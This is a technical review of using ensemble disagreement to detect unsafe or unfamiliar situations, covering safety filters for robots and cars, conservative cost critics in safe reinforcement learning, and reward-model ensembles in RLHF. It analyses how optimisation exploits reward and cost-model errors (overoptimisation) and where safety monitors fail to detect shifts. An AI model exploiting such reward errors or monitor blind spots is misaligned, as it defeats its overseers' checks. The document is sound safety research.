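Two driving studies compare disagreement with actual failures, but in networks that imitate a driver. One of them, *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), trained an ensemble on expert driving in one simulated town, then tested it on roundabouts, hills and unusual turns. Each member estimated how likely an expert would be to follow a given route. In 50 scenes that ended in a crash, the study found that the variance between members' estimates four seconds earlier was a useful warning, while a single model's estimate was not.

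Using the disagreement to choose a route improved results on both hills and roundabouts, but most roundabout trials still failed. On hills, a single model reached its destination without an infraction in 70% of trials, compared with 87.5% for an ensemble that rated each route by its worst score from any member. On roundabouts, the figures were 20% and 42%. An ensemble may detect that a situation is unfamiliar without being able to find a safe route through it.

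*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) tested how well ensembles of 2 to 120 steering networks detect failures, in which the car leaves the track. The networks had learned to drive around a simulated track in sunshine. The benchmark included 51 laps in rain, fog, snow or darkness, and tests of deliberately faulty driving networks in sunny weather, with 265 failures in total. The ensembles detected most failures without false alarms.

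That result is weaker than it sounds because the study counted false alarms only on sunny laps. An alarm that went off continuously whenever it snowed would have scored perfectly on the snowy laps. A developer whose vehicle must drive in snow needs to know which moments in the snow are dangerous, and this scoring doesn't measure whether the alarm can identify them.

### UNISafe

Instead of raising an alarm, a safety filter can treat disagreement as a kind of failure and steer away from it. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, do this for camera-guided robots with a method called UNISafe. A world model predicts the next latent state, $z'$, from the current one, $z$, and an action $a$. A classifier $\ell(z)$, trained on labelled failures, is positive for safe states and negative for failures. The long-run safety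 value is

$$V(z)=\min\big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\big\} ,$$

which is the lowest safety margin the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If $V(z)$ is negative, the model predicts that failure is unavoidable. The filter replaces an action if it would bring $V$ down to a small positive threshold.

This value can be too high when a forecast drifts from an unfamiliar state back to a familiar one. In one example, a simulated car enters a failure region that was missing from the training data, and the forecast immediately shows it in a safe place.

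UNISafe therefore adds an ensemble of $K$ networks that each predict the next latent state as a normal distribution $\hat f_k$. Their disagreement is

$$u=H_2\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat f_k\Big)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k H_2(\hat f_k),\qquad H_2(p)=-\log\int p(z)^2\,dz .$$

This has the same form as the mutual-information score, but uses a different entropy that is quick to compute for normal distributions. UNISafe then replaces $\ell(z)$ with

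$$\min\big\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\big\} ,$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. Any disagreement above the threshold $\epsilon$ makes this negative, so it counts as a failure in the same way as a toppled block. Because the safety value looks ahead, the filter can turn the robot away before it reaches such a state.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction on held-out recordings from the training conditions. In their main simulation, they took the 95th percentile of the disagreement in each of 100 recordings and used the 96th smallest of these values as the threshold. This makes false alarms rare in familiar conditions, but it doesn't guarantee how often the disagreement will exceed the threshold in unfamiliar ones.

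The filter's accuracy depends heavily on the exact threshold. In a test with a simulated car whose failure region was absent from the training data, the filter correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, it caught only 43% of the unsafe states. A shift that lowered all the disagreement scores by the same amount would have a similar effect, even if every unsafe state still scored higher than every safe one.

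They also tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table shows results from 1,000 starting positions, and its last column is calculated from the others. All versions except the first two count high uncertainty as a failure, but they measure it differently.

| Filter | Actions replaced | Failed | Unfinished | Failures among finished attempts |
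|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41% | 1% | 41% |
| Known failures only | 7% | 30% | 1% | 31% |
| UNISafe | 38% | 20% | 8% | 22% |
| Variance of the members' means | 51% | 18% | 28% | 25% |
| Largest noise estimate of any member | 39% | 25% | 11% | 28% |

The last version serves as a rough control, like the constant penalty in Kahn and colleagues' experiment. It replaced about as many actions as UNISafe, but its failure rate was five percentage points higher, so UNISafe's advantage did not come only from intervening more. The version that used the variance of the means had the fewest failures overall, partly because it often did not finish. UNISafe failed less often among finished attempts.

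This test used the same environment as training, so any shift came from the actions the robot tried. That makes the test closest to policy-induced shift. The result was similar for a real robot arm playing Jenga. When Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had collapsed the tower, UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than a filter without the disagreement score.

Seo and colleagues also changed the real arm's visual input. With a differently coloured target block, disagreement stayed below the threshold and the filter kept working normally. When the camera images differed greatly from those in training, disagreement was high even for the filter's fallback actions, so the robot stopped. These were demonstrations, without failure rates. Seo and colleagues say that the method assumes a familiar, safe starting state with no unknown disturbances, so they do not claim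 that it handles hidden changes such as a wet floor.

### When the world changes but the images do not

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested UNISafe on such changes while developing an alternative filter. They trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives, then added a slippery patch on which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. This is mainly a conditional shift, like the one in wet aisle C.

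Disagreement stayed below UNISafe's threshold until the car collided. Across the map, it was not noticeably different inside and outside the patch. The networks had all learned the old speed and kept predicting it. The latent state also reflects earlier images, so the faster movement could in principle have made it look unfamiliar, but disagreement did not noticeably increase.

Their own filter measures the error between each predicted latent state and the one inferred from the next camera image. This error rose sharply as soon as the car reached the patch, and the filter steered the car away in time. The filter sets its safety margin by adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the margin as errors come in. Unlike disagreement, the error is available only after the car has begun to slip, so the method works only if there is still time to react.

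UNISafe's disagreement missed the slippery patch but responded to changes in a second simulation, in which a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When Cao and Bansal changed the time step of the world model's predictions or delayed its images by up to four steps, the disagreement repeatedly crossed the threshold, and UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of all the filters. But the arm often stalled because UNISafe kept overriding the task in states it treated as failures. Cao and Bansal's filter had more failures than UNISafe but the highest success rate.

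They suggest that the arm's more complex movements and contacts make disagreement more likely. Setting the threshold on held-out recordings does not prevent this, because the filter's own interventions can take the arm into states the recordings don't cover. Stalling is usually less harmful than breaking a vase, but a low failure rate achieved by stalling does not show that disagreement identified the dangerous actions.

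In the third test, a real robot arm had to use a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 recorded successes and 20 recorded failures in each of three conditions with each of four filters, for 480 runs. A run failed if the tomato ended up outside the bin, so failures in these runs are real violations.

In the training conditions, every filter rescued a significant number of the throws that would otherwise have failed. When the arm jerked the tomato out suddenly, UNISafe still rescued many, because the unusual action raised the disagreement. Two filters that did not use disagreement prevented few of these failures. UNISafe did much worse when images were delayed by ten steps, about two thirds of a second. In one example from this condition, its score stayed below the threshold while the prediction error was high. The best of the three older filters rescued only half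 as many throws as UNISafe.

Each delayed image probably looked ordinary on its own, and Cao and Bansal give the same explanation. But the images no longer matched the arm's present position. The replays followed fixed sequences of actions, so they could not reproduce the stalling seen in simulation. With 20 replays per group, one more or one fewer rescue changes a rate by five percentage points.

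### Ensembles of whole safety filters

An ensemble can also consist of complete safety filters, each with its own safety value and fallback policy. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) trained five such filters, differing only in their random seeds, for a simulated car that overtakes another while a third approaches. They tested each filter in 50 trials and counted a collision or leaving the road as a violation.

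Results varied widely between seeds. Without a filter, 46% of trials ended in a violation. The correction in the table is the amount Tabbara and colleagues subtracted from each member's safety value, based on how much that member had overestimated safety on 10,000 labelled states.

| Member | Correction | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
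| 2 | 2.37 | 22% |

The corrections rank the violation rates perfectly, although the first four rates are only one violation apart. Their information comes from labelled outcomes, not from disagreement. The difference between members 2 and 3 is probably real, because the 95% interval for one violation in 50 trials reaches about 11% and the interval for 11 violations starts slightly above that.

The filter with the largest correction had the most violations, even though a larger correction should make a filter more cautious. Tabbara and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift. In training, the fallback policy took over only when danger was close. With a large correction, it takes over much earlier, in states it has rarely seen, and may act unpredictably. The safety system itself changes the inputs, as in policy-induced shift.

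The ensemble had a violation rate of 4% or 6%, depending on how it switched between the members' fallback policies. Both rates were lower than the worst member's, but 50 trials are too few to tell whether the ensemble was better or worse than the best member.

The ensemble intervened only if every member classified the next state as unsafe, so disagreement between members let the planned action through. When it intervened, it followed the fallback policy of the member with the highest corrected safety value. Tabbara and colleagues did not compare the spread of the members' safety values with the violations. Using camera images from simulated accidents, Tabbara (2024) had earlier found in *Learning Ensembles of Vision-based Safety Control Filters* that diverse ensembles told safe from unsafe states more accurately than their individual members did. Both studies therefore provide evidence about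 the ensemble's combined prediction, not about disagreement between its members.

### The missing comparison

There appears to be no published plot of a learned cost function's disagreement against the violation rate after the environment has changed. Lütjens and colleagues come close, because they predict collisions, change the inputs and count the collisions that occur. But they compare two agents within each condition, rather than comparing collision rates between inputs with low and high disagreement.

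Such a plot is hard to draw for a system that acts on its disagreement. If a filter blocks every manoeuvre with high disagreement, nobody learns how many of them would have ended in a collision. The plot needs recordings in which disagreement did not influence the driving. McAllister and colleagues' data meet this condition because a random controller drove the car in their simulations. They tested all the models on fixed recordings, including those from the second building.

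Dividing the 29,138 motions from that building into ten equal groups by disagreement would put about 2,900 in each. If the motions were independent, a group with a crash rate above about 3.4% would contain the 100 crashes needed to measure its rate to within about 20%. The analysis would also have to compare motions with similar mean predictions. The mean limits the variance, so when most predictions are low, motions with higher disagreement tend to have higher predicted risk. A plot that ignored the mean could therefore show crashes rising with disagreement even if disagreement gave no information beyond the mean.

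## Safety margins built from disagreement during policy training

A policy trained against a learned cost favours actions whose cost the model understates. Developers often try to compensate by adding a margin to the predicted cost wherever the members of an ensemble disagree. How well this works depends on how much of the error the members share.

### How choosing an action understates its cost

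Suppose the warehouse robot can take any of ten routes, each with a true cost of 0.2. A cost model estimates each route's cost with an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.05. The robot takes the route with the lowest estimate. The lowest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations below zero, so the estimate for the chosen route averages

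$$0.2-1.54\times0.05\approx0.123 .$$

The lowest estimate understates the true cost by about 0.077. The model has no bias on any single route, so the bias comes entirely from choosing the lowest estimate. The same effect arises when developers train language models against reward models.

Averaging five models reduces the effect if their errors are independent. The standard deviation of the average's error falls to $0.05/\sqrt5\approx0.022$, and the understatement falls to 0.034. But models trained on the same records tend to make some of the same errors. Suppose that 80% of each model's error variance comes from an error that all five make on a given route, and that this shared error varies from route to route. The variance of the average's error is then

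$$0.05^2\times\Big(0.8+\frac{0.2}{5}\Big)=0.0021 .$$

The error of the ensemble's average has a standard deviation of 0.046, and the understatement is about 0.07, almost as large as with one model. The spread among members reflects only their separate errors, which have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.2\times0.05^2}\approx0.022$. Sharing errors therefore more than halves the spread and doubles the understatement.

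The table shows how two common margins affect the average estimated cost of the chosen route in this example, when the true cost is 0.2.

| Estimate used to choose the route | Independent errors | 80% of variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five models | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Average plus two standard deviations | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Highest of the five estimates | 0.21 | 0.15 |

With a cost limit of 0.18 and independent errors, either margin would on average put even the route with the lowest estimated cost over the limit. With shared errors, either margin would on average let the robot take a route that actually exceeds the limit. This is partly because the robot adds the margin before choosing a route, so it also favours routes on which the models happen to agree.

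### Mean plus *k* standard deviations

Many methods for constrained problems use a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a weight on cost that training adjusts. They solve

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q_r-\lambda\,(Q_c-d)\big],$$

where $Q_r$ is the predicted total future reward, $Q_c$ is the cost critic's prediction and $d$ is the limit. The weight rises while the estimated cost exceeds the limit and falls otherwise.

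Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that errors in cost are more harmful than errors in reward in primal-dual methods. A reward estimate can be useful as long as it ranks actions correctly, but these methods compare the cost estimate with a fixed limit, so the cost estimate's scale also matters. If the true cost is above the limit and the estimate is below it, the weight on cost falls when it should rise.

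The selection effect also builds up over time. A cost critic learns partly from its own predictions, since its training target is the immediate cost plus the discounted cost it predicts for the next action. If the policy picked that next action for its low predicted cost, the target is too low, and the underestimate spreads to earlier steps. Wu and colleagues expect this to be worse in off-policy methods, which reuse data recorded under earlier policies. They compared a standard off-policy method's estimates with the average cost of 100 test episodes and found that the method severely underestimated the cost and often broke the limit.

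Their method, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), replaces the estimate with

$$\hat Q_c=\bar Q_c+k\,\sigma_c ,$$

where $\bar Q_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of several critics' predictions. The critics learn from the same data and differ only in their starting weights. A further change to the objective makes the policy oscillate less near the limit. The policy then collects more data of the kind it needs, the critics' disagreement shrinks, and so does the margin.

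In tests without the margin ($k=0$), the policy violated the constraint significantly more often, and on two of the three tasks compared, it never settled within the limit. Higher values of $k$ generally lowered the cost but could also reduce the reward.

Wu and colleagues partly checked the scale of the margin by plotting the difference between $\hat Q_c$ and the cost measured in test episodes. For a simulated hopping robot, $\hat Q_c$ started too high and gradually approached the measured cost. In a navigation task with rare costs, it failed to overstate the cost early in training, when a margin is most needed. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning from rare costs, which affects any system with rare violations. The comparison tests the average level of the estimate and does not show whether disagreement was higher where the errors were larger.

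CAL was also tested on a real advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers. The policy placed bids for a week at a time without updates, and a violation meant missing an advertiser's target return on investment. CAL's violation rate fell from 30.6% in the first week to 17.3% in the fourth, compared with 31.9% and 19.5% for the baseline that did best in the fourth week. In that week, CAL also brought in more than twice as much in payments as that baseline. But violation rates fell for all the methods, which means much of the improvement did not depend on the margin, and a 17% violation rate is far from a safe bound.

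Some uncertainty margins do not use disagreement between models. *CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains an ensemble of world models and subtracts a margin from the predicted next state before checking its safety. The margin is a multiple of the members' average noise estimate, so it would be no larger if two members predicted that the robot would stop on opposite sides of a shelf than if they agreed.

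### The most cautious member

Another rule uses the highest cost that any member predicts. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to four cost critics, so that one critic's underestimate cannot make an action pass as safe. The paper calls this a heuristic. In training, the critics learn from the higher prediction of two critics drawn at random with replacement. One time in four, both draws pick the same critic, so taking the higher prediction adds no caution.

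A small ensemble may not be cautious enough even if its members' errors are independent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Off-Policy Constrained Reinforcement Learning through Adaptive Ensemble C Estimation*, analyse a choice among equally costly actions when each critic's error is equally likely to be anywhere between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. If the errors are independent and the policy cares only about cost, the highest of $N$ estimates for the chosen one of ten actions has an average error of

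$$\tau\left(2\prod_{i=1}^{10}\frac{i}{i+1/N}-1\right).$$

With two critics the average error is $-0.46\,\tau$, so the most cautious estimate still understates the cost, on average, by almost half the largest possible error. It takes four critics to bring the average error close to zero.

The right amount of caution also changes during training. On a hopping robot with a speed limit, Zhang and colleagues fixed the weight on cost at four levels and compared the lowest, highest and average of two critics' estimates with the true cost. The same kind of estimate could be too high at one weight and too low at another. This makes sense because training does not push a policy toward low cost estimates when cost has no weight.

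Adaptive ensemble C-learning (AEC) adjusts how cautious its cost estimate is by dropping some of the critics' lowest or highest estimates and averaging the rest. It decides how many to drop by running the policy and comparing the critics' predictions with the costs that follow. The measured error determines the direction of the correction, while disagreement among the critics only limits its size. If all the critics predict the same wrong cost, dropping some of their estimates doesn't change the average.

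One version of AEC had average costs below the limit on all nine simulated tasks. Another exceeded the limit on four, by less than 0.3% on three and by 12% on the fourth. Zhang and colleagues also found that it matters which states the critics' predictions come from. The limit applies to whole runs, so AEC compares it with predictions from starting states only. When they averaged over all recorded states instead, the policy stayed well below the limit on one task and far exceeded it on another. They measured the average error of the cost estimates, but not whether the critics' disagreement tracked that error.

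*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) also identifies underestimated cost as a key cause of violations during training. Its method, which needs no ensemble, stores unsafe states and adds an extra cost for going near them. The paper reports significantly fewer violations with similar performance. The stored states could help catch an error that every critic makes, but only near unsafe states the policy has already visited.

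### A penalty on disagreement alone

The method in *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) has one part that controls the average cost and another that discourages actions on which five cost critics disagree. Each critic trains on a random 80% of the examples in each update. The disagreement penalty comes from a formula for pricing financial options, but with the paper's settings it reduces to about 0.0022 times the critics' standard deviation. The paper states that disagreement does not prove an action unsafe or agreement prove it safe.

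The average cost was below the limit in all five simulated tasks. On one navigation task it was 0.098 per step against a limit of 0.65, while three standard methods that control the average cost had costs between 0.44 and 2.29. Little of this clearly comes from disagreement, however. The penalty acts only when the weight on cost is above zero, which was true of 14% of the recorded policy updates, and of just 0.1% on a simulated four-legged robot. In shorter training runs, removing the penalty had mixed effects:

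| | Button task | Pushing task | Hopping robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost with penalty | 0.285 | 0.290 | 0.007 |
| Average cost without penalty | 0.216 | 0.305 | 0.009 |
| Worst of 20 episodes with penalty | 0.414 | 0.515 | 0.007 |
| Worst of 20 episodes without penalty | 0.356 | 0.550 | 0.009 |

These are averages over five training runs, and most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

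Unlike the earlier studies, this one tested directly whether the critics' errors are larger when they disagree more. Across 15 trained policies and 223,607 time steps, the rank correlation between the critics' disagreement and their error in predicting future cost was −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Disagreement also identified the largest tenth of errors little better than chance, scoring 0.52 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

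Disagreement among the critics was much better at picking out the steps that incurred a large cost, with a score of 0.87 on the seven policies that had any such steps. The task may have built in this link between disagreement and violations, which developers want, because the large cost applied whenever the robot's observations, taken together, exceeded a certain size. Unusually large observations are probably also unfamiliar, so the critics might disagree on them whatever their cost. A real violation, such as hitting a shelf, can happen in an ordinary-looking position.

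Hou and colleagues tested how disagreement responds to missing data by removing the fifth of the data with the largest observations and retraining the critics. Disagreement then identified the missing region with a score of 0.75, compared with 0.59 after removing the same amount of data at random, but its correlation with the critics' errors did not improve. That correlation did improve when the critics learned from the full costs of completed episodes instead of from a target that relied on another network's predictions. All five critics had shared that target, so they could all learn its errors without disagreeing.

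### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

When developers infer a constraint from expert behaviour, both the constraint and its future cost are uncertain. Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, treat the two uncertainties separately. Their method handles randomness in the outcome by predicting the full distribution of future costs and limiting the average of the worst outcomes. It measures epistemic uncertainty in the constraint by running the constraint model several times with different dropout masks and computing the mutual-information score.

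The method trains the constraint model to lower this score rather than adding the score to the cost. It lowers the score partly by generating extra trajectories that resemble the expert's or the current policy's. On three grid worlds where 1% of moves were random, the method violated the constraint in 13%, 9% and 34% of runs, compared with 33%, 19% and 45% for the best of the other methods on each grid.

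Those comparisons show safer policies, but they do not test whether the score matched the constraint model's errors. It may not have, because the generated trajectories come from models of the existing data and so add no new observations of what the expert would avoid. Training also lowers the score directly, which makes a low score weaker evidence that the constraint is right.

CA-ICRL, the method introduced in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024), lets the developer choose a confidence level. It represents the probability that a trajectory is acceptable by a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. At 90% confidence, the method uses the distribution's 10th percentile instead of its mean. For a Beta distribution with parameters 8 and 2, the mean is 0.8 and the 10th percentile is 0.63. With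 ten times as much evidence in the same proportions, the 10th percentile rises to 0.75, so more demonstrations can justify a looser constraint.

At 70% confidence, the violation rate was below 30% on four of five simulated robots. The exception was a pendulum task on which all the methods struggled. At 80% confidence, the rate was below 20% on a walking robot with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations. Subramanian and colleagues present these results as consistent with the chosen confidence levels.

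That is a weaker test than checking calibration. The confidence level is the probability that the inferred constraint is at least as strict as the true one, while the violation rate is the share of runs that break the true constraint. A slightly loose constraint might lead to violations in 1% of runs or in all of them. A violation rate of 5% would also have been consistent with 70% confidence. To test the confidence level, researchers would have to infer the constraint from many separate sets of demonstrations and count how often it was strict enough.

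Liu and colleagues note that the network in CA-ICRL produces larger Beta parameters, and so greater certainty, as the number of demonstrations grows. For the robot without a moisture sensor, a thousand more demonstrations on dry floors would therefore also increase its certainty on wet floors.

### The most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which a worst-member rule would bound risk. The paper considers a committee whose members represent different theories of the world, all equally compatible with the data, and assumes that one unknown member is correct. The committee's highest risk estimate then cannot be too low, because the correct estimate is among those compared, whereas the average can be too low if the correct member is in the minority.

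In practice some theories are more plausible than others, so the method weights each one by its posterior probability, which is its probability after taking the data into account. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the probability that the true theory had before any data, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

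$$P(\text{harm under the true theory})\;\le\;\max_{\text{kept theories}}P(\text{harm under the theory}) .$$

This holds for all time steps and actions at once, so a policy can search for the action with the lowest bound without making the bound fail more often. The margins in the earlier example lacked this property.

This differs from an ensemble in the loading ramp example, where the collision risk is 10% under a mild rule and 90% under a severe one. If the severe rule starts with a probability of 2% and the existing records fit both rules equally well, its probability stays at 2%. With $\delta=5\%$, $\alpha$ must be just under 0.001 to cover the case where the severe rule is true. The method therefore keeps the severe rule and uses a risk of 90%. If an ensemble's members have all converged to the average of 11.6%, their maximum is also 11.6%, so taking the maximum is only useful if the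 candidates are distinct theories.

The guarantee also requires the candidate theories to include the true one, with a prior probability above zero. For the wet floor, at least one theory must allow braking to change while the sensor readings stay the same. The result permits such theories because it does not assume that conditions stay constant. But a theory in which the floor turns slippery tomorrow fits today's records as well as one in which it stays dry. If the method keeps the slippery-floor theory, the robot may have to treat every fast manoeuvre as dangerous, even on a dry floor. Bengio and colleagues list limiting this excess caution as an open problem.

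Faulty labels cause a similar problem. One theory may predict when harm happens, and another when the system records it. Both fit the data equally well as long as the recording works. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the method is likely to keep both theories, and the robot could then avoid actions that might disable its own bumper switch. If the switch has already failed, new records start to fit the wrong theory better.

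Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that exploded if a payout was too high. There were 1,024 candidate theories, and the true one was always among them. The bound blocked almost every action when $\alpha$ was close to 0, but few when it was close to 1, and explosions were then frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as averaging the theories' predictions.

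Pooling the results hid some dangerous errors. At large values of $\alpha$, the estimated risk was still too high more often than the theory required, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, the estimate was usually too low. Even perfect knowledge of the risk did not prevent explosions when the limit per action was loose, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each lead to an explosion 93% of the time.

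For realistic problems, nobody can compute the posterior probabilities exactly, so Bengio and colleagues expect neural networks to estimate them. The estimated bound would then have its own errors, which a policy could learn to exploit. If the estimated bounds for ten equally risky actions had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest estimate would again be too low by 0.077 on average.

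## Reward-model ensembles under optimisation

Training a language model against a reward model raises the same problem as the robot's choice among routes, because the highest-scoring outputs tend to be ones whose scores are too high. Experiments with reward models therefore show how ensemble disagreement behaves under strong policy-induced shift. Only some of the results carry over to constraints, because reward models learn preferences rather than violations.

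### From comparisons to an optimised model

For each training example, a labeller reads two responses to a prompt $x$ and picks the better one. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of picking $y_1$ over $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred})=L\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad L(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

A difference of 2 means an 88% chance. Training adjusts $r$ to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.

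Developers then use the reward model in two main ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses from the language model and returns the one with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the language model itself to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

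Both methods move the outputs away from the responses that people compared. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence from $\pi_0$ is at most $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 8.4 for 12,500. RLHF typically moves the outputs much further. The KL penalty limits this movement but does not correct the reward model's errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the penalty also keeps the policy near $\pi_0$ rather than near the labelled responses, which usually came from other models.

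### Preferences have no zero

Because only differences in reward matter, two reward models can agree on every preference even if one scores every response 7 points higher. If such offsets are large, the lowest score in an ensemble always comes from the member with the lowest offset, and the ensemble acts like a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two rewards in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

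In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) measured how much of the disagreement comes from offsets. They trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, then used them to score responses from RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons, on a scale from 1 to 20.

| Type of prompt | Median variance of the preferred response's score | Median variance of the difference between the two scores |
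|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Difficult chat | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

If the models' errors on the two responses were independent, the difference between the two scores would have about twice the variance of a single score. Its variance is far lower, so the models disagree mostly about the general level of the scores. Of the two measures, raw-score variance and difference variance, chat prompts are lowest on one and highest on the other. A developer who flagged the answers with the most disputed raw scores would therefore check the wrong prompts.

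A constraint needs a fixed level, which the cost model in Safe RLHF gets from its safety labels. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) writes out its training loss, which for one comparison is

$$-\ln L\big(c_h-c_l\big)-\ln L\big(s_h c_h\big)-\ln L\big(s_l c_l\big).$$

Here $c_h$ and $c_l$ are the predicted costs of the more and the less harmful response, and each $s$ is 1 if the labeller called that response unsafe and −1 otherwise. Suppose the model gives an unsafe response a cost of 3 and a safe one a cost of 1. The ranking is right, but a positive cost means harmful, so the model misclassifies the safe response. Subtracting 2 from both costs leaves the first term unchanged and reduces the sum of the other two from 1.36 to 0.63.

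$L(c)$ is then an estimate of the probability that a response is unsafe, and developers can check its calibration against labels, as they would for a collision model. But the cost also has to fit the comparisons. If labellers reliably agree on which of two unsafe responses is worse, the first term pushes the two costs apart, even if that makes the probabilities less accurate.

Dai and colleagues then maximise the helpfulness reward while limiting the average cost, which doesn't measure how often responses are unsafe. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4. This meets a limit of zero, even though the cost model gives the tenth response a 99% chance of being unsafe.

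*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint. Its method replaces Safe RLHF's limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). Such a guarantee can account for chance variation in a sample of responses, but it covers the cost model's errors only if people, rather than the cost model, label that sample.

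Evaluations can have the same weakness. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that Safe RLHF lowered the costs of a chatbot's answers to adversarial prompts, but those costs came from the cost model used in training. Training selects for low predicted costs, so the scores probably fell by more than the actual harm did.

### The first ensembles of reward models

The methods above use a single cost model, so most evidence about ensembles comes from reward models. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) made several copies of one pretrained language model, gave each a new random final layer, and fine-tuned each on a different random half of a set of human comparisons between summaries. The ensemble's average prediction was well calibrated, meaning that labellers preferred the summary it favoured about as often as it predicted.

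It is harder to test whether disagreement among ensemble members is informative, because human choices are noisy and nobody knows the true probabilities behind them. Gleave and Irving therefore trained an "oracle" reward model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the true probabilities. They drew new labels from the oracle, trained ensembles on part of the data, and compared the variance among members with the gap between the ensemble's probabilities and the oracle's. If the oracle rates two summaries as nearly equal, an ensemble that does the same is not counted as wrong.

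The rank correlation between variance and error was at most 0.36, and it rose modestly with more members and larger models. Labelling the comparisons on which members disagreed most worked no better than labelling random ones. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they started from the same pretrained model. The weak correlation is compatible with the good calibration, since the average prediction can be right across a group of comparisons even if the members' spread does not identify the individual errors. Gleave and Irving did not optimise a policy against the ensembles, so the correlation might be different after policy-induced shift.

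Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, did optimise against an ensemble. Overoptimisation means that the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward starts to fall. To measure it cheaply, they used a large "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human labellers. The gold model labelled the training comparisons and later judged the results. The ensembles had five much smaller members, which differed only in their random seeds. Coste and colleagues tried three ways of combining the members' rewards:

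$$\bar r,\qquad \min_m r_m,\qquad \bar r-\lambda v ,$$

where $v$ is the variance across members.

In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses, all three rules for combining the ensemble's scores raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single reward model. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among people, the gain was about 75%. With flipped labels, the plain average still overoptimised, but the two more cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. Without an ensemble, eliminating it needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which significantly hurt performance.

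The set-up is easier for ensembles in one respect, because randomly flipped labels do not push the reward in a consistent direction. Human labellers may share a preference for long or confident answers, which every ensemble member would learn. Such a bias cannot be detected when the same gold model supplies the labels and scores the results, because its scores define what is correct.

### Errors that every member rewards

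Eisenstein and colleagues tested Gleave and Irving's explanation directly, using human comparisons. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, accuracy on comparisons of Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

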